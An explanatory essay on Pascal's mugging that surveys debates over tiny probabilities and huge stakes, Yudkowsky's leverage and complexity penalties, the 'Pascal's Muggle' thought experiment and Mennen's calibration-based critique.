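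That confidence is also based on people's ample experience of strangers who promise a fortune in return for a small advance. This experience supports a low probability for all such promises, but it does not support reducing the probability in proportion to the number of lives promised when that number rises from a googol to a googolplex. So the reply makes it legitimate to reconsider the prior, but lowering it by that much still requires a further argument.

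### Long shots and wasted journeys

A correction can also block too much, because sensible people act on some very small probabilities. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis, 2022) gives several examples. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, but pilots still plan before each take-off for the loss of an engine. Astronomers search for planet-killing asteroids, although the chance of a strike is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. By one estimate, the probability that a single vote decides an election among n voters is between 1/n and 10/n, which is at most one in a million when ten million or more people vote.

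Lewis concludes that worries about Pascal's mugging are misplaced when the probability is one in a million or higher. Someone who thinks airlines spend too much on safety would have to show that the costs outweigh the expected benefits, and could not dismiss the risk merely because it is small.

Few people in this debate want to give up asteroid defence, but they disagree about what distinguishes it from the mugging. A reader of Lewis's post argued that even a one-in-a-trillion chance deserves its full weight if it rests on good astronomical data, but that an invented number does not. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* likewise contrasts offers that have equal expected value but strike most people very differently because only one involves magic.

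It is also difficult to decide whether to count risks one at a time or together. Lewis roughly estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries an eight-in-a-million risk of injury. A rule that ignored every risk below one in 100,000 would permit each crossing, but someone who crossed that way once a day for fifty years would have more than a one-in-eight chance of being hurt.

The requirement to avoid predictable loss is the most contested, and Lin's St Petersburg ticket can be used to test it. A stranger across town has a ticket for a separate but identical gamble and offers to swap it for hers and add $100. The round trip costs only $50, so Lin sets off. When she arrives, she learns that the coin for the stranger's ticket has already come up heads, on the fourth flip, so that ticket is worth $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, including $116, so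 she refuses the swap and goes home with her original ticket and $50 less. She could have predicted this before she left, because any result would have made the stranger's ticket worth a finite sum.

Lin might try to plan around her own future choices, but Russell and Isaacs show that a small change to the story defeats this too. Suppose the stranger is coming to tell her how her ticket has turned out and then offer to swap, this time charging her $100. She foresees that any finite result will tempt her to accept. Before she hears the result, that swap looks worse to her than losing $50, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. She has paid to avoid information, even though she could have heard it and kept her ticket for free.

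Several philosophers deny that such losses show anyone to be irrational:

- Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss hold that rationality governs a person at a single time. Lin today and Lin on the porch are then like two players in a game, each of whom acts reasonably although together they do badly.
- Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argue that nobody can fault Lin's reasoning at either stage. They add that where someone has infinitely many plans to choose from, every plan may be worse than some other, so that choosing an inferior one is no disgrace.
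- Lara Buchak rejects Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that if you would prefer one option to another however some question turned out, you prefer it before you know the answer. Arguments from predictable loss are among the main supports for that principle.

Russell and Isaacs answer that Lin did have a plan that no other plan beats, which was to stay at home. They add that the argument from single times, if it works, undermines the standard case for expected utility as much as their own, so a defender of expected utility can't use it only against theirs. One could advise Lin to settle on a plan and stick to it even after it comes to look bad, but Russell and Isaacs consider this giving up, since decision theory would then guide her on only one occasion. Their replies don't refute someone who is content to abandon the standard case altogether and treat a predictable loss as one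 drawback to weigh against others.

### Does anyone owe a universal answer?

The requirements assume that a general rule is worth having, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts. He responds to a puzzle from *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a tenth of one per cent, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

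Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects is reckless (their word for fanatical), timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory implies that trades like the whole series are worth making. A timid theory implies that some slight drop in probability is not worth accepting, however much the prize grows. A non-transitive theory ranks A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

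Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, recommends a fourth option, to stop treating formal decision theory as a standard of rationality. He regards it as a model, and models fail outside their range. Physicists use both quantum mechanics and general relativity without having reconciled them, and people made rational choices for hundreds of thousands of years before anybody calculated an expected utility. He thinks we may disregard the theory's recommendations when probabilities fall below some vague threshold. He doesn't specify the threshold because he denies that it has a precise value.

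In the comments, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that informality doesn't help, because anyone disposed to make some choice at each step of the devil's series will be reckless, timid or non-transitive. This seems right. The devil can raise his offer as much as he likes at each step. If at every step some raise would win you over, and your preferences are transitive, you end up preferring the last ticket to the first. If at some step no raise would be enough, you are timid there, and a vague threshold only makes that step harder to identify.

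Schwitzgebel replied that he need not commit himself in advance, because a genuine offer of 10^500 years would upset his picture of the world so much that he can't now say what would be reasonable, or even whether the person alive at the end would still be him. That is a fair answer about the devil, but it works less well for the mugger, because there he does give advice, which is to disregard the calculation. We can then ask whether this advice would also permit ignoring asteroids, and whether following it repeatedly would lead to predictable losses. Some people also can't wait to decide. Yudkowsky's original worry was about a machine whose designers have to write the rule down beforehand.

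The comparison with physics only partly supports Schwitzgebel, since physicists also treat the clash between their two theories as a reason to look for a better one. By his own account, the breakdown may not be rare either. He and Jacob Barandes argue that standard physics makes it likely that almost every action has infinitely many good and bad consequences, so that its expected value is infinity minus infinity. He therefore recommends ignoring the extremely distant future. But if the formal theory breaks down for almost every action, an exemption for huge values also applies to everyday choices, such as what to have for dinner, and we need to explain why the nearer consequences should be the ones that count.

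## How the leverage penalty works

Anyone who values lives linearly and refuses the mugger must think his promise extremely improbable. Suppose five dollars given to an ordinary charity would save a thousandth of a life. Refusing an offer to save n lives then makes sense only if the chance that paying will save them is below 1 in 1,000n. A corrected prior therefore has to fall at least as fast as the number of lives promised grows. The complexity penalty doesn't lower the probability that fast, because a googolplex takes only a few more bits to describe than a googol.

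The leverage penalty builds this fall into the prior. It divides a hypothesis's probability by n, the number of people whose fate you alone would decide if the hypothesis were true. If q is the probability that the hypothesis would have had without the penalty, then

expected lives saved = (q / n) × n = q

The expected gain doesn't depend on n, the number of lives the mugger offers. If he raises his offer from a googol lives to a googolplex, he multiplies the prize and divides its probability by the same number. If q is one in a million, the expected gain is a millionth of a life for either offer. Evidence can still raise it to about L × q, if the mugger shows you something that is L times more likely if his story is true than if it is false. But for a very large n, no evidence could make the story itself credible.

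A similar cancellation occurs in elections. One vote among n has roughly a 1/n chance of deciding a result that affects roughly n people, so the expected number of people it affects is about one, whether the election is in a village or a large country. We accept this because we know how elections work, and the leverage penalty needs a comparable fact about the world to support it.

### Why few people can decide the fate of many

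The economist Robin Hanson first proposed the penalty in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*. He argued that positions of power over very many people are rare. Suppose 3↑↑↑3 people exist, and only one of them has power over all the others. Before you know anything about who you are, the chance that you are that person is 1 in 3↑↑↑3.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky turned this into a more general limit. An outcome usually depends on several people's choices, and a life usually turns on more than one event, so he used two loose definitions with an allowance of ten in each:

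- **Sole responsibility.** You are solely responsible for an event if the chain of causes behind it runs through no more than 10 people's decisions. At most 10 people can be solely responsible for any one event.
- **Fate.** An event decides your fate if it matters so much that about ten events of that size would largely settle how well your life goes. Your fate can be decided on at most 10 occasions.

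Now count the pairs that consist of a person and someone solely responsible for deciding that person's fate. Each person belongs to at most 10 × 10 = 100 pairs as the one affected, so a population of N people contains at most 100N pairs. Anyone who decides the fate of X people uses up X pairs. There is room for at most 100N/X such deciders, and the chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is at most

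(100N / X) / N = 100 / X

For example, in a population of a million, at most 10,000 people, or one in a hundred, could each decide the fate of 10,000 others.

The 100 is the product of the two allowances. More generous definitions would give a larger constant, but the limit would still be inversely proportional to X. The argument assumes that N is finite. Yudkowsky replied that if problems arise only with infinity, perhaps infinity is at fault. The argument also assumes that you may treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who exists, which is controversial.

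If the argument works, someone could accept the penalty without knowing about the mugger. The penalty still violates the principle that probabilities should not depend on the stakes, but its justification is that great power over others is rare, which holds whether or not anyone likes the consequences. Many hypotheses about large populations also receive no penalty, such as the hypothesis that a googolplex people live somewhere beyond your influence.

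A penalty that counts only people would not stop the mugger in Bostrom's dialogue, because he offers the 10^18 happy days to Pascal himself and the choice would affect nobody else. Yudkowsky suggested a version that replaces people with causal nodes, the points in a network of causes and effects. A randomly chosen node has at most a 100/X chance of being uniquely placed to affect X others. If we treat each day of Pascal's life as a node, only one day in 10^18 is the day he decides about the wallet. Dividing his original probability of 10^−16 by 10^18 gives 10^−34, so the expected gain is 10^−16 happy days, far less than the one happy day his wallet is worth.

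### Adding a complexity penalty

A prior of 1/n would not by itself justify refusing to pay. In an exchange from *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people for five dollars, and his victim gives this a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3. The expected result is one life saved for five dollars, which the mugger calls a pretty good bargain. The victim haggles him down to a penny for 3↑↑↑3/500 lives, gives that offer a probability of 500/3↑↑↑3, and pays.

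The sum over all possible promises is a bigger problem. If an act has a 1/n chance of saving n lives for every n, each possibility contributes one expected life, so the total, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, is infinite. These priors also aren't proper probabilities, because the priors for values of n between any number and three times that number add up to more than one. Priors proportional to 1/n² would have a finite total, but each n would then contribute expected lives in proportion to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … also grows without limit.

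Yudkowsky therefore combined the two penalties. For a promise of n lives, the combined prior is

P(n) = 2^−K(n) / n

Here K(n) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs n. A self-delimiting program marks its own end, so no complete program is also the beginning of a longer one. The expected number of lives saved is then

Σ n × 2^−K(n) / n = Σ 2^−K(n)

This sum is at most 1. The reason is a result about codes that Weisstein, in *Kraft Inequality*, states in general form. A short proof appears in Télécom Paris' *See why the series in the definition of algorithmic probability always converges*:

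1. Write "0." in front of a program and read the result as a binary fraction. The program 10 then corresponds to all the numbers that begin 0.10 in binary, which run from 1/2 to 3/4. In general, a program of l bits corresponds to an interval of length 2^−l.
2. Two of these intervals can overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, and self-delimiting programs never are.
3. All the intervals lie between 0 and 1 without overlapping, so their lengths add up to at most 1.

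Each n has its own shortest program, so the sum of 2^−K(n) includes only some of these intervals and also cannot exceed 1. This limit holds only because programs must mark their own end. If every string of bits counted as a program, there would be 2^l programs of length l, each with weight 2^−l. Each length would then add 1 to the total, which would again be infinite.

The same argument works for whole hypotheses as well as for numbers, provided each puts a finite number of people in your power. With Yudkowsky's factor of 100, the expected number of lives at stake across all of them is at most 100. For any particular mugger it is far smaller, because his story is complicated. Suppose, as before, that his story takes 1,000 bits to specify when he promises a googol lives, and allow 20 more bits for either of the larger numbers below. Leaving out the factor of 100, the expected gains are:

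| Lives promised | Complexity penalty only | Leverage penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A googol | 10^−201 | 1 | 10^−301 |
| A googolplex | 10^(10^100 − 307) | 1 | 10^−307 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 3↑↑↑3 / 10^307 | 1 | 10^−307 |

With both penalties in place, a bigger promise actually makes the offer slightly worse if the number takes more bits to describe.

The combined prior also escapes the proofs by de Blanc that expected utility diverges, and it does so without excluding any computable hypothesis.

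The limit applies only to the difference your own act makes. *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, a blog post, points out that the leverage argument gives no reason to think the expected size of the population is finite. A universe of n people that you can't affect keeps its full weight of 2^−K(n), and the sum of n × 2^−K(n) is infinite. The expected total value of the world may therefore still be undefined, so someone using the combined prior has to compare acts by the differences they make.

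### Can we still believe that we live early in history?

A penalty strong enough to stop the mugger might also stop us from believing that people alive today can affect a vast future. Yudkowsky tested this with rough figures. About 10^11 humans have lived so far, for no more than a century or so each. The galaxies that our descendants could reach contain about 10^80 atoms, and he supposed that these could support about 10^80 centuries of life, a figure he chose for convenience. If all that life depends on what happens on Earth, then 10^11 people share responsibility for it. Keeping the allowance of 10 fate-deciding occasions, the prior probability of being one of them is about

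(10^11 × 10) / 10^80 = 10^−68

Since 10^68 is roughly 2^226, overcoming this prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, only as much as you get from recording 226 coin flips.

Sensory data can overcome the prior only if it is much likelier for an early human than for anyone else. The amount of data isn't enough, since our eyes send the brain about a megabit per second even when we look at a screen full of static. Ordinary experience plausibly meets the condition. If civilisation does spread through the galaxies, hardly any of the later 10^80 life-centuries will involve sitting in a biological body in a room on Earth, remembering a world that has not yet settled space. If fewer than one in 10^69 of them contains an experience like yours, looking around the room is enough to overcome the prior.

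The leverage penalty thus allows you to believe that you have great influence as long as your experiences are at least as rare as your influence is large. Being special among early humans adds little to the penalty. Suppose 10,000 people make major contributions to a project that saves the whole future. If you are among the first 10^11 humans, the probability that you are one of those contributors is 10^−7, so you need only about 23 more bits of evidence to believe it. Memories of working on the project or donating to it could easily supply them. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who accepts that they are an early human has already accepted most of the improbability.

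This conclusion depends on how common such experiences are. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that later civilisations run simulations of their ancestors, so that the experience of looking around your room occurs in 10^20 simulations for every time it occurs in the original world. You would then probably be in a simulation, and your expected influence would be much lower. But 10^80 life-centuries divided equally among 10^11 people is 10^69 each, and dividing that by 10^20 still leaves 10^49. The leverage penalty also doesn't require you to believe in the simulations.

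The calculation compares being an early human with being someone else in the same long history. It does not settle whether your experiences also favour a long history over a short one, which depends on how observers should be counted.

Living early also doesn't guarantee unusual influence, so looking around a room can show you that you live early without showing you how much good you can do. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the philosopher MacAskill (2020) argues that we probably do not live at the most influential time ever. He measures a time's influence by how much expected good someone can do then by spending a unit of resources directly, which depends partly on what people know. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at what he calls a pivotal time but not an influential one. Yudkowsky's 10^11 people include everyone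 in that position. MacAskill finds some strong arguments that this century is unusually influential, but he doesn't think they make it likely to be the most influential.

### Dividing up a fixed amount of reality

Hanson's argument supports the leverage penalty and Occam's razor supports the complexity penalty, but the two penalties are separate ideas and might not be compatible. Yudkowsky regards beliefs as a map that ideally corresponds to some territory, so he wanted to know whether there could be a reality in which a prior combining both penalties gave the true frequencies.

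His best candidate draws on the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure exists as a universe of its own. Suppose each universe has a share of reality equal to 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that generates it. If a universe has n causal nodes and its share is split equally among them, each node gets 2^−K/n, which is the combined prior. The total over all universes is at most 1, for the same reason as before.

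Suppose one universe needs 10 bits to describe and has 1,000 nodes, and another needs 12 bits and has a googolplex of nodes. The first has a share of 1/1,024, so each of its nodes gets about a millionth. The second has a share of 1/4,096, but each node gets only a googolplexth of that. A node that controls the whole second universe therefore controls 1/4,096 of reality, and would control no more if the universe had 3↑↑↑3 nodes instead. This also deals with the problem of infinite expected populations, because adding people to a universe divides its share more finely without making it larger.

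Yudkowsky called the quantity being divided "magical reality fluid", a deliberately bad name to remind himself that he didn't understand it. He saw a possible precedent, though only an analogy, in quantum mechanics, where amplitude (the quantity that determines the probabilities of outcomes) seems to divide among different worlds while its total stays the same. He described the whole proposal as "both recent and weak even by my standards", and acknowledged that part of its appeal was that it made his sums converge, which gives it little independent support. The proposal also works only if every universe has finitely many nodes or there is some way to divide a finite share among infinitely many.

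*More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* argues that we have no especially strong reason to believe in such a quantity, and certainly shouldn't be sure of it, so we still need to decide what to value if it doesn't exist. An infinite universe that is much the same everywhere might have no natural way to divide its share, because no place in it is easier to single out than any other. We could treat the shares as measuring how much we care about different people instead of how real they are. But then it is hard to explain why an experience should matter less in one place than in another if no less of it exists there.

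Both versions also put an upper limit on utility. If the total amount of reality is 1, and there is a limit to how good each unit of it can be, then total value is limited too. An agent that believes its own share of reality is 10^−100 can conclude that nobody controls more than 10^100 times as much. If a mugger claims to control 3↑↑↑3 times as much as the agent, that claim implies that the agent's share is at most 1/3↑↑↑3.

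## What strong evidence does to a tiny prior

A leverage penalty justifies refusing a mugger who offers only his word. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagined what would happen if the mugger then produced evidence. (A Muggle, in the Harry Potter novels, is a person without magic.)

The mugger asks for five dollars and promises to save a googolplex lives. The listener refuses because he puts the probability that he could have so much influence at about one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into black robes with tiny galaxies inside them, and a gap opens in the sky. Through it, the listener sees the mugger sitting at a console with a green button, which the mugger says will save everybody. People in the next street scream, so they can evidently see the gap too.

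The listener still refuses. He is willing to believe that the mugger is a "Matrix Lord", someone who runs our world as a simulation, but not that a googolplex people will live if he hands over five dollars. The mugger offers to rearrange the planets and wait for the observatories to confirm it. The listener replies that neither this nor any other evidence could be enough.

### How much evidence fits into a lifetime

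The listener would need evidence of about a googolplex to one to reach even odds. Yudkowsky estimated that nobody could receive evidence stronger than about 10^(10^26) to one in a century. He assumed that the senses deliver a million bits a second and that each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong. A century has about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so it brings in about 3.2 × 10^15 bits. A bit with that error rate can favour one hypothesis over another by at most about a trillion to one. The strongest possible evidence is therefore about

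(10^12)^(3.2 × 10^15) ≈ 10^(4 × 10^16)

Yudkowsky's figure is far higher than his assumptions require, but even that much evidence would hardly help. It would raise the listener's probability from 10^(−10^100) to 10^(−10^100 + 10^26), which changes the exponent by one part in 10^74.

This ceiling depends on the fact that human perception is fallible, since the axioms of probability alone don't impose it. A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* pointed out that the axioms allow you to give the sight of a burning hole in the sky a prior of 1 in 3↑↑↑3, and one glimpse of it could then convince you of almost anything. Another reader replied that nobody should be so sure of what they will see, because people hallucinate.

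Hallucination also explains why the listener can't be persuaded. Let h be the chance that he would have exactly this experience even though the mugger's promise to save N people is false. After the experience, the odds that the promise is true are at most about

(1/N) / h

If h is one in a trillion and N is a googolplex, the odds are a trillion to a googolplex. The mugger can perform more wonders, but the listener could be hallucinating those too. The listener says that even the chance of all his neurons randomly rearranging in a way that produces false evidence is higher than one in a googolplex.

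Supposing that the mugger is honest doesn't help, because the universe would then contain at least a googolplex people, and a great many of them would hallucinate a scene like this one by chance. Yudkowsky added that Boltzmann brains should be much more common than people who really can affect 3↑↑↑3 others. *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains* (2024) describes these as randomly formed configurations of matter that are conscious, at least briefly. In a large enough universe, most of the beings with your present experiences and apparent memories would be Boltzmann brains. But the paper also notes that it seems crazy to be very confident that you are one. The reasoning that lets the listener reject the mugger's claim therefore also gives him reason to doubt that the alley is real.

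This does not justify dismissing evidence for ordinary improbable claims. If a claim has a prior of one in a million and the chance of hallucinating the evidence is one in a trillion, the same formula gives odds of about a million to one in the claim's favour. Yudkowsky warned that people can become Muggles even when no astronomical numbers are involved. Someone might start with a one-in-a-million chance of doing something important, then discount every sign of success because deluded people see such signs too. No evidence could change this person's mind, even though strong evidence can overcome a one-in-a-million prior.

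The size of the stakes therefore determines whether evidence can still overcome a penalised prior. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a blog post, defends priors that shrink in proportion to the stakes and notes that evidence may still overcome them. Evidence can overcome the 10^−68 prior for being an early human, but not a prior of one in a googolplex or the prior of zero that the post recommends for infinite stakes.

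### A theory too important to be true

A few days after meeting the mugger, the listener is at work in a physics institute when a colleague brings him simple equations that explain dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. The equations fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. He calculates that if she is right, our descendants could use dark energy for computing and create about a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if humanity destroys itself first, so their existence depends on what people on Earth do now. He assigns a prior of about one in a googolplex to people today affecting that many lives, and tells her that the equations must be wrong.

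She suggests that the effects of her actions might cancel out exactly, leaving the future unchanged. He replies that only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so her share of the influence could hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. She would still be responsible for 10^(10^100 − 13) people, which he finds just as incredible.

A leverage penalty applies only to hypotheses on which people now alive decide what happens to the googolplex, so it doesn't strictly force him to reject the equations. He could accept them and conclude that humanity will die out first whatever anyone does, or that he isn't really living near the beginning of history. But he would have to be sure of this to within about one part in a googolplex, and no discovery about humanity's prospects could make him less sure, even though we normally treat those prospects as something to investigate.

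A reader raised a further puzzle about bystanders in the street, who can also see the burning sky. They have no influence over the googolplex, so perhaps they may believe the mugger. But a bystander who stepped forward to help would then have to divide his probability by a googolplex. This is absurd, because bystanders who see the same sky and hear the same promise as the listener have the same evidence.

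The puzzle goes away if the penalty applies to where you are as well as to what you can do. Being near someone who decides the fate of N people is almost as rare as being that person. On Yudkowsky's count, at most a fraction 100/N of all people can be such deciders. If each had a thousand bystanders, at most 100,000/N of all people could be bystanders. The crowd should therefore be nearly as sceptical as the listener. This makes their beliefs consistent, but it also makes everyone in the street a Muggle, someone who keeps disbelieving the mugger despite strong evidence.

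### Paying someone you are sure is lying

Yudkowsky later noticed that a leverage penalty no longer justifies keeping the money once the sky has opened. Suppose the mugger promises to save 3↑↑↑3 lives and the listener assigns this a prior probability of 1/3↑↑↑3. That morning he would have put the chance of seeing such a sky at less than one in a billion, so he takes the likelihood ratio to be at least a billion to one. Bayes's theorem raises his probability to about 10^9/3↑↑↑3. The 3↑↑↑3 cancels as before, so the expected number of lives saved is now a billion.

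The listener says that the probability is so tiny that "God couldn't find it with an electron microscope", and hands over the five dollars.

This behaviour is much better. The listener pays when the mugger produces evidence but refuses when he only makes a promise, however large.

Yudkowsky nevertheless found the reasoning suspicious and "overly clever". He was nervous about someone who hands over money under a burning sky while claiming that it has practically no chance of doing any good. The problem is that the listener, while paying the mugger, should also be willing to bet his house against a bystander's penny that the mugger is lying. He takes the claim seriously only when deciding whether to pay, because there the stakes are large enough to cancel his disbelief.

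A reader suggested a more natural reason for paying. The listener might remain sure that the mugger can't save 3↑↑↑3 people but think that he could save a billion. The penalty for a billion is only 10^−9, which evidence of this strength can offset, so paying would seem to have a fair chance of doing some good. But this reasoning works only if someone who falsely promises to save 3↑↑↑3 people is likely to save some smaller number, and the mugger has given no reason to believe that.

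The repair also works less well once the complexity penalty is added. Before any evidence, a 1,020-bit story then has an expected gain of about 10^−307 lives. Evidence of a billion to one raises that only to 10^−298, so the listener should still refuse. If giving five dollars to charity saves a thousandth of a life, the mugger's offer matches that only with evidence of about 10^304 to one. But if the listener has even a one-in-a-trillion chance of hallucinating whatever the mugger does next, the likelihood ratio can never exceed a trillion, so the combined penalty makes him a Muggle again for a story this complicated.

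### Deciding that the prior was wrong

Yudkowsky expected to react differently himself. He would stare at the sky, admit that he had to rethink a lot of things, and listen carefully to any explanation the mugger could give of why 1 in 3↑↑↑3 had been the wrong prior. He would also hand over the five dollars and offer another twenty for some further requests. He would abandon his old prior instead of multiplying it by a likelihood ratio, and he called this a super-update.

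In the case where the sky has not opened, the mugger tries to exploit this admission. He argues that if Yudkowsky would take him seriously after seeing the sky open, and no evidence can be stronger than 10^(10^26) to one, then Yudkowsky must already give the story a probability of at least about 10^(−10^26). Multiplying that probability by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives an enormous expected return on five dollars. The mugger calls this the method of imaginary updates.

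Yudkowsky admits that his refusal is logically incoherent but defends it as a consequence of limited computing power. Suppose you believe some mathematical axioms but can't see whether theorem X follows from them, so you give X a probability of 50%. Then someone shows you a lemma Y, which clearly follows from the axioms and clearly implies X. You now give 90% to X and Y together. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so you also raise your probability for X to at least 90%. The axioms implied X all along, but you hadn't noticed. Similarly, Yudkowsky says, he could realize on seeing the sky that he had misjudged what prior the story deserved.

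He adds an argument from calibration. Suppose you give a claim a probability of 10^−100 and then see evidence of 10^10 to one in its favour. If the claim is false, you should see misleading evidence that strong on at most one occasion in ten billion, or about once in ten billion days if you have one occasion a day. So when you do see it, you should suspect that the evidence is weaker than it looks or that the prior was badly wrong, rather than just update to a probability of 10^−90.

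The mugger asks whether Yudkowsky could make 3↑↑↑3 statements as confident as this one and be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky says he couldn't, but he can't raise the probability of every strange claim to allow for his own fallibility, because the probabilities would add up to more than one. He needs some sign that a particular claim deserves a second look. The burning sky would be such a sign, but he tells the mugger that being asked to imagine it isn't enough.

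In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that the idea of a super-update was "actually very underspecified". It leaves open how much evidence should trigger the revision and what should replace the old prior. Another commenter asked why a machine that used this rule wouldn't protect itself against the rule in advance. By the machine's own prior, any future observation of this kind is almost certainly a hallucination or a sensor fault, so it would want to stop its later self from being fooled.

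### A bet on the side

Alex Mennen, who later wrote *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, criticised both responses to the sky in December 2017. He began with a bet. After producing overwhelming evidence, the mugger mentions that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, another proposition, X, is also true. X is fairly improbable and unrelated to vast populations, and you can bet on it with a third party.

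Suppose X had a probability of 1 in 1,000 before you met the mugger, and a bookmaker offers odds of 500 to 1. At that probability, you would expect to lose about 50 cents per dollar staked. But if you now think there is a 1% chance that the mugger is telling the truth, then X has a probability of at least 1%, and you would expect to gain about four dollars per dollar staked. Mennen thinks most people would be cautious and confused but would still see an opportunity. Someone who really gives the mugger's story a probability of 10^9/3↑↑↑3 would see none, because the mugger's remark would not change their probability for X.

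The example tests belief at ordinary stakes, where an enormous payoff can't compensate for an infinitesimal probability. It counts heavily against both paying the mugger and keeping the leverage prior. The best reply is that people might bet on X for another reason. A being who can tear open the sky probably knows many things we don't, and he might have mentioned X because it is true, even if he is lying about the lives. But we can rule this out by choosing an X that he would have no reason to mention unless his whole story were true. If you would still take the bet, you assign his story a higher probability than the leverage penalty allows.

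Yudkowsky can accept this result for someone who has seen the sky open. On his preferred account, that person has already given up the prior and may bet on X like anyone else. Mennen goes further and concludes that such a person never had a leverage prior.

### Evidence that you have only imagined

Mennen's reason is that the analogy with the theorem supports the mugger. You can revise your opinion of X just by thinking of the lemma Y, without observing anything. In the alley, the corresponding change would happen as soon as someone described the burning sky. You might estimate that, if you saw it, you would put the chance that the mugger was honest at about 1 in 1,000, and that the chance of seeing it is about 10^−12. Your probability now should then be at least the product of the two, 10^−15. Limited computing power could excuse you for not having considered the scene, but that excuse no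 longer applies once you have considered it and worked out how you would respond.

Yudkowsky (2008) had earlier recommended a similar exercise, taken from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?* You imagine a coin landing heads repeatedly and ask how many heads in a row would convince you that it was fixed. You can work out your current prior from the answer. If 20 heads would bring you to even odds that the coin always lands heads, your prior for that is about one in a million. Yudkowsky used the exercise to ask how many mysterious failures of the Large Hadron Collider would make him suspect that the machine could destroy the world.

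The strongest defence of Yudkowsky is an argument about betting. Suppose he gives the mugger's story a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑3 but knows that he would raise it to 1 in 1,000 if the sky opened. Today he would sell, for practically nothing, a ticket that pays $1,000 if the sky opens and the story is true. If the sky does open, he will value the ticket at a dollar and buy it back at that price, losing a dollar whether or not the story is true. With a small extra bet on whether the sky opens, he loses money in every case.

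*Radical Probabilism*, an essay on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's ideas, observes that this argument works only if the bookmaker knows how his customer will update. If not even the customer knows, the bookmaker can't plan the trades. So only changes of mind that you can foresee have to follow Bayes's theorem. Someone who received a convincing proof that P = NP, a claim about computation that most experts reject, might not know what to think until they had studied it. Yudkowsky could say the same about the sky, since he predicted only that he would "shut up and listen", not that he would end up at 1 in 1,000.

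Real evidence may also be richer than anything we can imagine beforehand. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues that Bayes's rule needs loosening when learning that something is true also changes our minds about what made it true. A burning gap in the sky might be a projection, a symptom of a stroke or the work of a Matrix Lord. Someone who actually saw it could learn things about its cause that he had not thought to imagine.

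These considerations explain why Yudkowsky can't calculate his final opinion in advance, but they don't justify a present probability as low as 1 in 3↑↑↑3. *Radical Probabilism* holds that a reasoner who updates in unforeseeable ways must still obey conservation of expected evidence, which requires your present probability to equal the average of your possible later probabilities, each weighted by how likely you are to reach it. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks he has a one-in-a-trillion chance of seeing the sky open, and expects his probability afterwards to average only 1 in 10^100. His present probability should still be at least 10^−112, which is vastly larger than 1 in 3↑↑↑3.

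Yudkowsky can't dismiss the change of mind he foresees as a lapse, because he describes questioning his prior as "the sensible way for me to react". If he foresaw the change but didn't endorse it, he could avoid the problem. You may expect that a skilled hypnotist could convince you that you are Napoleon, but that is no reason to take the idea seriously now.

### Calibration and a floor under probabilities

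Mennen makes the same point about calibration in a form that applies to any tiny prior. Suppose you give the mugger's story a probability of 1/N. Let R be the event that evidence one day properly raises your probability for the story to 10^−15 or more. If you are well calibrated, the story is true in at least 10^−15 of the cases in which R happens. So

1/N ≥ P(R) × 10^−15

and therefore

P(R) ≤ 10^15 / N

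If N is 3↑↑↑3, you should be practically certain that you will never have good reason to raise your probability even to one in a quadrillion. By Yudkowsky's own account, seeing the burning sky would give you such a reason. But the probability of seeing it is far higher than 10^15/3↑↑↑3, if only because you might hallucinate it. So if you hold this prior and would revise it on seeing the sky, you expect to revise it far more often than the prior allows.

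Yudkowsky's best answer is that 1 in 3↑↑↑3 was a rough figure, not a considered estimate. He says he gives infinitesimal probabilities to hypotheses he has had no reason to single out, so that his probabilities can add up to one. Such a figure may be badly calibrated, and strong evidence is a good reason to replace it. But he had hardly overlooked the mugger's story, which he had been thinking about since 2007.

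Mennen also doubts that a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑3 means anything if the person who assigns it would abandon it so readily. We can't explain it as a willingness to bet at odds of 3↑↑↑3 to one, because that would need a currency whose value stays proportional to its amount even at that scale, and whether anything has that property is part of the dispute. At ordinary stakes, he argues, the probability can only mean that you will keep acting as if the claim were false unless you see evidence that favors it by roughly 3↑↑↑3 to one. Someone who would reconsider after a few minutes under a burning sky doesn't fit that description.

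Mennen proposes a "strong Cromwell's rule". Under the ordinary Cromwell's rule, people should not give a probability of zero to anything that might be true. Under Mennen's version, they should not give any empirical hypothesis a probability below about 10^(−10^26), the reciprocal of Yudkowsky's limit on evidence. He thinks hypotheses simple enough to describe in a thought experiment should have far higher probabilities than that. The rule doesn't make the probabilities add up to more than one, because a person can't consider anything like 10^(10^26) mutually exclusive hypotheses.

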